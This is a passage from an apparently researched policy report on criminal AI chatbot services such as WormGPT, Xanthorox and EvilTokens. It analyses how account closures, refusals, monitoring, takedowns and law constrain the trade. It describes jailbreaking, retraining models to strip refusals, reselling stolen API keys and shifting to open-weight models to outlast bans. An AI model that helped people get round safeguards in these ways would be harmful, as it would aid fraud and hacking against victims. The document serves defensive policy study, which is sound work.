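One such case shows that a novice can benefit, but not how often novices do. Such benefits seem to have been rare among people who posted on open forums up to July 2026. Researchers could look for hidden successes by following new forum members over several years and checking whether those who joined after 2022 began selling working tools sooner than earlier newcomers did. The CrimeBB dataset goes back far enough for that comparison, although a seller who started sooner might have bought or copied the tool.

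## Where safeguards can stop the trade

A safeguard that does not stop a determined criminal can still make a criminal business too expensive to run. Its effect depends on who can see the misuse, how quickly they act, and what sellers and buyers can use instead. Criminologists call it *displacement* when offenders switch to a substitute because one route has closed. Nearly every measure against malicious chatbots causes some displacement, but the substitutes are often weaker, more expensive or harder to find, and some offenders give up.

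### How the cases ended

A takedown in September 2026 shows how many companies may have to act together. EvilTokens, a service sold on Telegram since February, helped criminals break into email accounts, search them for upcoming payments and impersonate people the victim trusted. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that it cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes. With a court's permission, Microsoft and dozens of other companies seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains. London police arrested two men, who are now on bail. EvilTokens used several AI models, and OpenAI, the network company Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase helped take it down.

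The table compares EvilTokens with the main cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Who altered the model | Who could see the misuse | Who could end it | What ended it, if anything | What substitute remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT and Evil-GPT | Nobody; the models answered without a jailbreak | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI retired the models for other reasons | Newer models with free jailbreaks |
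| Original WormGPT | Its makers, who reportedly retrained GPT-J | Its makers | Its makers, or the host of their website | Its makers closed it after publicity | Imitators and jailbroken mainstream models |
| Xanthorox | Its creator | Google and its other suppliers | Each supplier, for its own models | Google closed its accounts, but the sales site stayed up | Other suppliers' models |
| Kriminal | Its operators | Probably xAI, for most requests | Its suppliers and hosts, acting together | No public action by August 2026 | Other rented models |
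| Storm-2139 | The group's toolmakers, who bypassed the filters | Microsoft, and key owners through their bills | Microsoft and the key owners | Microsoft sued and seized a website | Stolen keys for other companies' models |
| Luciferus | Its seller or an earlier modifier | Its seller | Its seller, or the host of its website | Nothing known | Any other copy of an uncensored model |
| British ransomware seller | Nobody | Anthropic, during development | Anthropic, during development | Anthropic banned the account | Copies already sold, and other models |
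| EvilTokens | Not public | Suppliers of its models | Several companies and the police | Court-approved seizures and two arrests | Other phishing services |

Developers and cloud companies could act in most of these cases because they ran the models. But they could still miss the abuse even with access to the requests. Google confirmed that Xanthorox was using its models only after Trend Micro sent it evidence. With WormGPT and Luciferus, the model's developer had no requests to inspect and no account to close.

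Some substitute remained in every case, though it was not always as good. A free chatbot can write a phishing email, but an AI agent that spends hours looking for a way into a company's network needs a much stronger model. Safeguards on the best models should therefore do more to prevent ambitious break-ins than simple scams.

### When closing accounts makes a seller unprofitable

The monthly profit of someone who sells a wrapper is roughly

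*N*·*p* − *m*·*a*·(30/*L*) − *F*

The seller has *N* subscribers who each pay *p*, and needs *m* upstream accounts running at any time. Each account costs *a* and lasts *L* days before the developer closes it, so the seller must replace it 30/*L* times a month. The seller also has fixed costs *F*, such as advertising, the website and their own time.

A hypothetical seller charges $60 a month, pays $50 for each account, needs one account for every ten subscribers and has fixed costs of $2,000.

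| Days an account lasts | Monthly profit with 50 subscribers | Monthly profit with 200 subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $750 | $9,000 |
| 10 | $250 | $7,000 |
| 7.5 | $0 | $6,000 |
| 5 | −$500 | $4,000 |
| 3 | −$1,500 | $0 |
| 2 | −$2,750 | −$5,000 |

The small seller breaks even when accounts last 7.5 days, and the large one when they last three. Both spend the same on accounts per subscriber, but fixed costs are $40 per subscriber for the small seller and only $10 for the large one. Closing accounts faster therefore drives out small sellers first. Their customers may then move to a larger seller, whose fixed costs per subscriber fall further. But at this price, even a very large seller loses money once accounts last less than 2.5 days, because replacing them costs more than $60 per subscriber.

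Sellers can also raise their prices. If accounts lasted three days, the seller with 50 subscribers could break even by charging $90 instead of $60, provided that nobody left. Expensive services can break even with shorter-lived accounts. With the same invented costs and two accounts, a seller with 13 subscribers paying $300 each would break even if accounts lasted a day and a half. That subscriber count and price are close to what is known of Xanthorox's early sales.

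The cost of an account matters as much as how long it lasts, because profit depends on the ratio between them. If accounts cost $5 instead of $50, the seller with 200 subscribers could lose every account after about seven hours and still break even. A developer that closes accounts quickly but lets anyone open new ones for almost nothing will achieve little. Usage limits on each account also help, because they force the seller to keep more accounts running. Hughes and colleagues found many forum users complaining that they soon reached these limits and looking for cheap premium accounts.

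The formula fits sellers who buy stolen or fraudulently opened accounts better than sellers who pay the developer for each request. Kriminal's operators top up their credit with their suppliers, so if an account is closed, they may only lose the unspent credit and have to open another account.

A seller who runs an open-weight model has no upstream account for a developer to close, so *L* does not apply. The seller pays for computing instead. Suppose that costs $20 a month per subscriber. Accounts cost the same if they last 7.5 days, so an open-weight model is cheaper when they last less than that. If customers would pay the same for a weaker model, the seller with 200 subscribers could switch and make a profit of $6,000 a month, however quickly developers closed accounts. At $35 a month, the price of the cheapest Luciferus subscription on the forum, the profit would be $1,000. Closing accounts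 faster may therefore push large sellers towards open-weight models well before it puts them out of business.

### Refusals, monitoring and stolen keys

Trained refusals affect anyone who uses a mainstream model, including someone using a stolen account. They made little difference to WolfGPT or Evil-GPT, whose models answered criminal requests anyway, and people can remove them from open-weight models such as the one that Luciferus probably uses. Stricter refusals also hinder honest users, particularly security testers and doctors.

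When a model refuses an offender's request, the offender can look for a jailbreak or try another developer's model. Many of the forum users in Hughes and colleagues' study thought DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than the American models. If one developer makes its refusals stricter and a comparable model stays lax, much of the misuse may move to the laxer model.

Monitoring covers more cases because a developer can find an account even after a jailbreak has worked. It might have caught Xanthorox sooner, and it allowed Anthropic to study the British ransomware seller. But closing accounts quickly means acting on less evidence. A developer might have 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to resellers of jailbroken access. A detector that catches 90 percent of the resellers and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 would flag 900 resellers and about 10,000 honest customers. Closing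 every flagged account immediately would cut off about 11 honest customers for each reseller. Having staff check the accounts first would spare most of those customers but give the resellers more time.

Identity checks make accounts more expensive to replace. They also exclude people who lack the right documents or do not want to give them to an AI company. Google Threat Intelligence Group has found software that purportedly opens accounts automatically and gets through phone verification, so weak checks may inconvenience honest customers more than professional offenders. Offenders who can't pass stronger checks can buy or steal an account from someone who did.

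Protecting customers' keys would have mattered most in the Storm-2139 case. Spending caps, narrower permissions and quick cancellation all make a stolen key less valuable. They also make the service somewhat less convenient, and a cap set too low can interrupt a customer's business. Even careful customers can lose their keys through software they rely on, as the attack on LiteLLM showed. Thieves who find fewer usable keys can still exploit free trials, start-up credit and stolen login sessions.

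Cancelling an API key can also disable some malware after it has infected a computer. Several experimental programs request new code from a model while they run, and Ciancaglini and Sancho call the model developer's ability to cancel their keys a "kill switch". However, the operators of PromptSpy, a malicious Android program that uses Gemini, can send it a replacement key without reinstalling it, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Ransomware 3.0, a demonstration program by researchers at New York University, avoids the need for a key by downloading an entire open-weight model. Each infection therefore requires a download of more than 10 gigabytes, which Ciancaglini and Sancho think defenders would soon notice.

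Retiring a model is most useful when it has much weaker safeguards than its successor, as may have been true of the Davinci models behind WolfGPT and Evil-GPT. A seller who is still paying attention can switch to the new model, and honest customers have to switch too. Developers already retire models regularly, so they could first retire those that criminals misuse most.

### Hosts, payments and shop fronts

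Hosts can act against open-weight services such as Luciferus, which model developers cannot stop. But a deployer whose host refuses service can move to a "bulletproof" host, which rents out servers and promises to ignore complaints. Hosts that apply strict rules may also remove models made for medicine or security testing.

Law enforcement can act against such hosts. Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, reported that the FBI had seized the domain of Virtualine, which had advertised hosting for all kinds of illegal activity. Virtualine received complaints from the authorities in three countries in January but kept its domain until October. A deployer who moves to a host like this may stay online for months longer, but has to trust a criminal supplier and no longer looks like an ordinary business, which had offered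 some protection.

Kriminal's site still looks ordinary. SecureWorld notes that even its cryptocurrency checkout resembles that of Stripe, a mainstream payment company. Removing the site from Google's search results would make the chatbot harder for casual buyers to find, but the chatbot would still work.

The best evidence about measures like these comes from *booters*, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters typically charge $10 to $20 a month, and their customers need little skill. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy computers to count attacks each week over five years. They compared the counts after police action or other disruption with the counts expected from growth and seasonal patterns.

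In October 2016, Hack Forums closed the section where booters advertised. Collier and colleagues found that attacks worldwide were 30 percent below the expected level for 13 weeks, the longest global drop in their study. They argue that the closure made booters harder to find and took away a place where customers compared them. Police action against booter customers in more than a dozen countries that December may also have contributed to the drop. Many sellers and buyers later moved to Discord and Telegram, where each booter ran its own channel.

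Cutting off booters' payments also drove away many of their customers. When PayPal closed accounts belonging to vDOS, a large booter, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably still made a profit until the police arrested its operators.

Chatbot sellers are unlikely to lose as many customers when payments are blocked, because most already take cryptocurrency. Payment companies can still stop them from accepting cards, which suit inexperienced buyers better than cryptocurrency, and exchanges can make it harder to turn cryptocurrency into cash. Companies may freeze honest customers' payments by mistake, particularly if they treat any unusual AI service as suspicious. Sellers who lose access to one exchange can look for another with fewer checks.

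### Takedowns, arrests and warnings

In a larger operation against booters in December 2018, the FBI seized 15 domains and announced three arrests, which took seven services offline immediately. Attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks, but attacks on targets in France hardly changed, perhaps because many French-speaking customers used different booters. Removing a few well-known chatbots sold in English might likewise have little effect on buyers who use Russian-language services.

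Closing one large booter had less effect. After police took down Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell by 21 percent, but only for three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled, which Collier and colleagues attribute to revenge. Prosecutions and sentences had no consistent effect.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines a bigger campaign. In December 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five of the booters returned under new addresses, typically within a day, but they attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent, depending on how the researchers counted them, for about six weeks and then recovered, even though visits to the returning sites did not. Customers had presumably found other booters or other ways to attack.

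Police seized another 13 domains in May 2023. This time all the booters returned, typically within two days, and the number of attacks barely changed. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first round had removed the less committed operators and left those who would put up with disruption. They also warn that even the six-week effect may be an overestimate, because attacks often decrease around Christmas. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose and monitor the booters, which makes their modest conclusion more believable.

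The two largest booters by self-reported attack counts survived both rounds of takedowns and did not take over the customers of those that closed. By contrast, the 2018 operation left one booter with about 60 percent of the market. Takedowns therefore don't always concentrate the market as the break-even calculation suggests.

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets kept increasing, and growth in Britain resumed within a few months of the campaign's end. Many young customers had apparently believed that booters were legal, and the warning deterred some of them.

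The agency later set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. They received about 7,000 visits in two months, and most of the activity was over within about a week. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that the sites also made customers wonder whether the next booter belonged to the police. Fake chatbots could raise the same doubt in a market where buyers already expect fraud. Warnings would probably work best on people looking for discounted Claude or ChatGPT accounts, because some of them may not realise that the sellers are breaking the rules, whereas people shopping for ransomware already know that it is illegal.

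Lawsuits and arrests can reach sellers whom account closures do not stop. EvilTokens charged $500 a month, so it could have afforded to replace accounts very often. With 50 subscribers and the invented costs from the calculation, it would break even even if each account lasted only eight hours. But legal action is slow. EvilTokens had been operating for about six months when Microsoft reported it to the London police in August, and the arrests followed in September. Legal action does little harm to honest customers unless a seizure affects a server or website they share with the seller. Operators who remain free can rebuild elsewhere, as LockBit did within a week of a major police operation against it.

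Companies and police increasingly accept that sellers will return. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) says the company tracks how criminals rebuild after a takedown, and that one aim is to "slow the system itself". Going after a supplier that several criminals share can help. One example is RedVDS, which rented out cheap virtual computers that criminals used with a phishing service called Tycoon 2FA (Microsoft, 2026). A broker who supplies accounts to many chatbot sellers would be a similar target.

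### How far the comparison with booters holds

Booters and chatbots are both cheap subscriptions aimed largely at people with limited skills, and both sometimes resell another supplier's service. Several small booters disappeared when Webstresser closed, and Collier and colleagues believe they had been passing their customers' orders to it. A wrapper depends on its supplier in the same way, but that supplier is usually a legitimate company, which can close an account at any time without a court order. Booters use hijacked or badly configured machines with many different owners, so no single company can cut them off. Wrappers should therefore be easier than booters to keep under constant pressure.

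Other differences make the chatbot trade harder to reduce. Someone who can't find a criminal chatbot can try a free mainstream one or download an open-weight model, but replacing a booter requires a network of machines to attack from. Malware written with a chatbot also remains usable after the chatbot closes, whereas a booter's customers can't use it to attack once it shuts down. The booter market recovered quickly after takedowns, and chatbot misuse may therefore recover even faster, at least for tasks that a free model can do.

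Researchers also can't measure the effects of police action against malicious chatbots as well as they can for booters. Each booter attack leaves traces that decoy computers can record, so Collier and colleagues could count attacks each week. Nobody has a weekly count of crimes committed with malicious chatbots. If police seized ten of these chatbots, researchers could see whether the websites returned and whether prices rose, but would struggle to tell whether there were fewer victims.

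Results from drug markets suggest that lessons from one criminal trade may not apply to another. Collier and colleagues cite a study which found that Operation Onymous, a police action against dark web drug markets, reduced the number of active dealers for about two months but had no lasting effect. Another study they cite found that harsh, well-publicised sentences seemed to increase those markets' revenue. Booter customers were easier to discourage, possibly because many had never thought of themselves as criminals.

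### Keeping the strongest models back

A developer can also limit its most capable model to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Wrapper sellers then have no ordinary account to buy, and access is already limited if someone finds a jailbreak.

Restricting access to models such as Mythos Preview would not have prevented any of the cases in the table, which involved models that were already public. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned to use an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It was highly confident that they had found or exploited the flaw with a model's help. The group did not think the model was Gemini and did not name another. Criminals were unlikely to have had access to Mythos Preview, so publicly available models could probably already do some of the work that restrictions are meant to prevent.

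Restricting access does the most harm to honest organisations outside the selected group. A small software company may face the same attackers as a large one without access to the best tool for finding its own mistakes. Developers can reduce this harm by admitting more organisations, but each one adds an account that someone could steal or misuse.

Underground offers of vetted accounts give a rough idea of how much restricting access could raise a seller's costs. If vetted accounts really sold for the $600 that one seller asked, the hypothetical wrapper seller with 200 subscribers at $60 each would need every account to last 36 days, compared with three days for accounts at $50. A cheap public service could hardly survive at that price, but a ransomware group expecting a large payment might still pay it.

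Offenders can also wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, before defenders had fixed many of the flaws they had found. Anthropic can control who uses its own models, but how long that restriction remains useful depends largely on when other developers release comparable ones.

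## What the law asks of developers, modifiers and deployers

Companies adopted most of the safeguards described so far voluntarily. As of December 2026, the law requires the developers of the strongest models to have some safeguards, but it places almost no obligations on the people who remove them. Selling an altered model can be a crime, but prosecutors have to prove what the seller intended or believed.

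The legal categories do not match the roles in the underground market. In the EU's AI Act, a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than private purposes, so the term fits a buyer better than a seller. Someone who sells a criminal chatbot would usually be the "provider" of an AI system, even if another company supplies the model inside it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Under this division, someone who sells a wrapper around another company's model would be an integrator, and someone who retrains a model to stop it refusing requests would be a fine-tuner.

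### Developers under the AI Act

The Act's rules for developers cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations). For many language models, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text.

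GPT-J, the model that WormGPT's makers reportedly used, has 6 billion parameters, and EleutherAI trained it on about 400 billion tokens. That training took about 1.4 × 10²² operations, a seventh of the threshold. The threshold is only a guide, so a smaller model can still count. But some free models that were good enough for the first criminal chatbots may fall outside these rules.

*Article 53*, the European Commission's online copy of that article of the EU AI Act, lists four main duties for developers of covered models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These four duties do not require the model to refuse any request.

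Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. The European Commission (2025) says a ban on commercial use disqualifies a model, but narrow restrictions to protect public safety can be acceptable. The developer also cannot charge for access, for example by offering the model only on a paid website. Since the exemption mostly removes paperwork, withdrawing it would do little to stop criminals from misusing a model.

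Developers of models with "systemic risk" have more demanding duties, even if the models are open source. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which lists attacks on computer systems among the risks they should assess.

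These duties continue as long as the model is on the market. A developer that hosts its model can meet them by changing filters or closing accounts, but one that publishes the model files has to do most of the work before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

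*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before 2 August 2025. These models include Mistral-7B and many of the others that people have since uncensored. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would also have limited effect, because it would not remove the copies that others hold.

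### Developers in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

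Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act to follow California's law more closely. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

Most of the crimes described in earlier sections fall outside these laws because of how the laws define a catastrophe. California's definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Even LockBit's ransoms came from thousands of separate attacks rather than one incident. A cyberattack also counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The extortion carried out with Claude Code would meet neither the harm threshold nor the oversight condition.

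The California law has no provisions specifically for people who resell access to someone else's model or remove its refusals. It could still help indirectly, because a developer that has to publish its safety plan may look for misuse more carefully. But the law does not require developers to find the accounts behind a service like Xanthorox.

### Modifiers and the one-third test

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), modifiers in principle become providers only if they significantly change the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. A practical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

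An example with invented numbers shows how high this threshold is. A developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A modifier then retrains it on 30 million tokens so that it stops refusing requests. The times in the table assume a single chip, of a type the Commission uses in one of its examples, running at half its maximum speed.

| | Tokens | Operations | Time on one chip |
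|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 46 years |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 15 years |
| Removing refusals | 30 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 49 minutes |

The modifier would need to do nearly 170,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. The original training and the retraining involve the same 8 billion parameters, so the modifier would cross the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. A modifier who used 100 times as many tokens as in the example would still be below a thousandth of the threshold.

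If modifiers cannot find out or estimate how much computing the developer used, the threshold is instead fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The example used less than one 20,000th of the lower threshold.

The indicator therefore measures how much work the modifier did, but the Commission's principle concerns the effect of the change. Removing refusals takes little work but has a large effect, as the tests in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* showed. If the original model had systemic risk, removing its refusals might well be significant under that principle, but the modifier would be far below the indicator.

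The European Commission set the threshold this high because it does not want every company that adapts a model for its own customers to take on a developer's duties. It admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says it may change its approach. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so for now a modifier who removes refusals is unlikely to face action under this part of the law.

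The Commission's method for estimating the total computing used to build a model counts the training of every model that went into a merge. It is unclear from the guidelines whether the same method applies to modifiers. If it does, a hobbyist who merged two similar models in an afternoon could exceed the threshold, while someone who removed all of a model's refusals would not.

A modifier who reaches the threshold would not necessarily have to restore any refusals either. The new provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the changes and the data used to make them. A modifier has to assess and reduce risks only if the original model was in the systemic-risk class.

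The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the main duties for developers of general-purpose models unchanged. It also amended a separate rule on people who turn an AI system into a "high-risk" one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that such a person may become the system's new provider. But the high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, not writing malware. The amendments also postponed most high-risk duties until at least December 2027.

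### A ban that depends on safeguards

The July 2026 amendments also introduced a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. Nobody may put an AI system on the EU market if its purpose is to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that were not made for this purpose if they lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification.

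The ban applies regardless of the amount of computing involved, so a deployer who offered the public an image model without filters could break the law without training anything. The ban would cover many of the images that Storm-2139's customers allegedly made, and it also applies to people who use a system to make such images.

The developer of an open-weight image model has some protection, because the ban does not cover results that require significant technical modification. People will probably disagree about what counts as significant, since removing a safeguard can be quick and cheap. The ban on child abuse material uses an older EU definition that concerns visual material, so it does not clearly cover the text role-play sites described in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. The amendments contain no similar ban on systems that write malware or phishing emails.

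### Making and supplying tools for computer crime

Older criminal laws cover hacking tools, whether or not the tools use AI. The main international standard is the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime. Article 6 requires countries to criminalise producing, selling or otherwise making available a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer offences. The person must act intentionally, without a right to do so, and with the aim that someone will use the program for such an offence. The article also covers buying or possessing a tool with the same aim. It protects authorised security testing, and countries can opt out of parts of the article.

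A general chatbot is not such a tool. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought this would make the offence too hard to prove. They also rejected covering every tool that could be used in a crime. The wording they chose usually excludes products with both lawful and unlawful uses. ChatGPT clearly has both, as do most uncensored models, which people use mainly for role-play and stories.

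A wrapper whose seller promotes it for writing malware comes much closer to meeting the definition. WormGPT's seller openly advertised it for illegal uses, which is useful evidence of its purpose. Other sellers are more careful. Xanthorox's creator said his service was for security research, and the British ransomware seller claimed to be offering an educational product. Courts do not have to believe such statements, but the defence can cite them in argument.

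Article 6 may also not cover a chatbot that writes emails to trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, although this is one of the things criminal chatbots do best. Article 6 covers tools for breaking into computers, intercepting data, and damaging data or systems, while fraud is in a different article.

British law is broader. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer an "article", such as a program or electronic data, intending that someone will use it for hacking or a related offence. Supplying an article is also an offence if the supplier merely believes that others are likely to use it in this way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

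Read literally, the word "likely" could worry the developer of any popular model, since some of the model's millions of customers will certainly misuse it. But a prosecution is improbable, because the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance directs prosecutors to consider whether a product has a large lawful market, whether the supplier sells it through legitimate channels and whether someone developed it mainly for crime. A mainstream chatbot easily passes these tests, unlike one sold on a hacking forum.

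In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to supply an article knowing that it is designed for fraud, or intending that someone will use it for fraud. The offence covers phishing tools and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The seller of a chatbot that writes convincing scam emails could therefore face a longer sentence than the seller of one that writes malware.

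Buyers can also break these laws. Section 3A makes it an offence to obtain an article in order to use it for hacking, even if the attack never happens. A visitor or researcher who only wants to see what the chatbot can do lacks the necessary intention.

### Prosecutions so far

No one who sold the chatbots described in earlier sections is publicly known to have faced charges for it. The closest case is EvilTokens, whose two suspected operators are on bail in London. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 is a civil lawsuit.

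British prosecutors have used the law against similar businesses. Adam Mudd, who created a booter called Titanium Stresser as a teenager, pleaded guilty to offences that included supplying an article for use in computer crime. In 2017, a court sentenced him to two years. The following year, Goncalo Esteves received the same sentence after selling crypters and a service for testing malware against antivirus software.

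Mudd's case is useful because a booter's customers never receive the attack program. They use it through a website, as Luciferus' customers do. Mudd's guilty plea suggests that it is not a very promising defence to argue that selling access is different from supplying an article. The plea does not settle the question, because Mudd did not dispute the point and the court did not have to decide it.

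The difficulty of finding sellers probably explains the lack of prosecutions better than the wording of the offences does. Many sellers are anonymous and take cryptocurrency. Russia, where some of these forums' users live, never joined the Budapest Convention.

### Whether a victim can sue

A victim might prefer to sue a company that is easy to find. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim against the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products released after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Models already on the market remain under rules from 1985, which did not clearly cover software.

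The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but it excludes pure information, such as the content of an e-book or the source code of a program. Courts may have to decide whether a file of model weights is software or information, and whether a chatbot's harmful answer is part of the product.

The rules for modifiers are stricter than the AI Act's. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. Where safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen, and either creates a new danger or increases the risk. Retraining a model for 49 minutes to remove its refusals could meet this test.

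Most victims of the crimes described here would still have no claim, because the directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm.
- Damage to property, except property used only for work.
- Loss or corruption of data that the victim did not use for work.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company that loses its files to ransomware cannot. A person whose only loss is money sent to a scammer cannot claim either. The directive does cover the loss if ransomware destroys someone's family photographs, but that person would also need to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the loss.

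Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability just because a criminal also contributed to the damage, and courts can presume that a product was defective if the technical evidence is too difficult for the victim to obtain. But a developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. That defence is strong if a modifier later removed the refusals.

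The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a paid product can still be liable for it. Victims who fall outside the directive can bring ordinary negligence claims under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

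### A reseller and a hobbyist

The table shows how these rules apply to two people. One sells a jailbroken commercial model to European customers for hacking. The other retrains an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests, then uploads it for free.

| | Reseller | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for models | Usually fall on the original developer | None in practice |
| AI Act duties for systems | Mainly labelling AI-generated content | Usually none for a bare model file |
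| Offence of supplying a tool | Likely | Unlikely without criminal intent or belief |
| Product Liability Directive | Possible for some individual victims | Excluded if the upload is not commercial |
| Contract or licence | Breaks the developer's terms | Depends on the original model's licence |

The AI Act applies to the reseller even if the business is outside the EU, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Its main requirement for such a service is that the provider of a system that generates text must mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can detect, so a phishing service would have to mark the emails it generates.

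In one situation, a reseller could also take on a model provider's duties without retraining the model. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's market, the Commission treats whoever builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU as the provider. The duties would include documentation and a copyright policy, which someone selling a hacking tool is unlikely to prepare.

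Criminal law is a more realistic threat to resellers, especially those who supply stolen access. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention also covers selling passwords, access codes and similar data, intending that they be used to enter a computer system illegally. Countries cannot opt out of this part. Prosecutors would not need to show that the buyer planned to write malware, because using the stolen key is itself the intended offence. A reseller who pays for an account and breaks its terms is harder to prosecute on this basis.

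The hobbyist has much less to worry about, because the retraining is far below the Commission's threshold and a free upload may not count as commercial activity. In Britain, the hobbyist could still commit an offence by uploading the model while believing that other people were likely to use it for hacking. Recommending the model on its page for breaking into company networks would be good evidence of that belief, but promoting it for role-play would not.

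The site that stores the file has few duties either. The European Commission treats the developer who uploads a model, not the site, as its provider. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts must let people report illegal content and can become liable if they know about it and fail to act. But an uncensored model is not usually illegal in itself, so a report may give the host no legal reason to remove it.

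A chain of lawful steps can therefore end in a crime for which only the last two people are clearly responsible. A developer publishes a model with refusals, a hobbyist removes them, a host stores the result, and an anonymous seller offers it to a buyer who defrauds a company. The seller and the buyer may both be offenders, but the company has no claim under the Product Liability Directive and may never learn who either of them is. If the seller instead rents a hosted model, the model's developer might be able to identify the account, but neither the AI Act nor California's law expressly requires the developer to check who is behind it.

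## Who ought to bear responsibility

Whether the law should do more for a company defrauded with an altered model depends on who is to blame for the fraud and who should have to pay for preventing it or compensating the victim. These can be different parties. Almost everyone would blame the buyer who committed the fraud, so the disagreement is mostly about the others involved, especially the developer.

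### The criminal's own choice

A developer's simplest defence is that somebody else committed the crime:

1. People are responsible for what they freely and knowingly choose to do.
2. The buyer freely and knowingly chose to commit fraud.
3. When such a choice comes between an earlier act and the harm, only the person who made the choice is responsible for the harm.
4. The developer is therefore not responsible for the fraud.

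The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a version of the third premise in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and English courts have accepted a similar principle. In 2007, the House of Lords ruled that a man who had handed over a syringe of heroin was not guilty of manslaughter, because the adult who died had chosen to inject it.

The main objection is that developers know some customers will commit crimes and can often hinder them cheaply. A criminal's free choice does not always excuse people who failed to prevent the crime. In 1970, the House of Lords held that the British government could be liable if officers whose job was to guard young offenders carelessly let them escape and damage a yacht, even though the offenders chose to escape.

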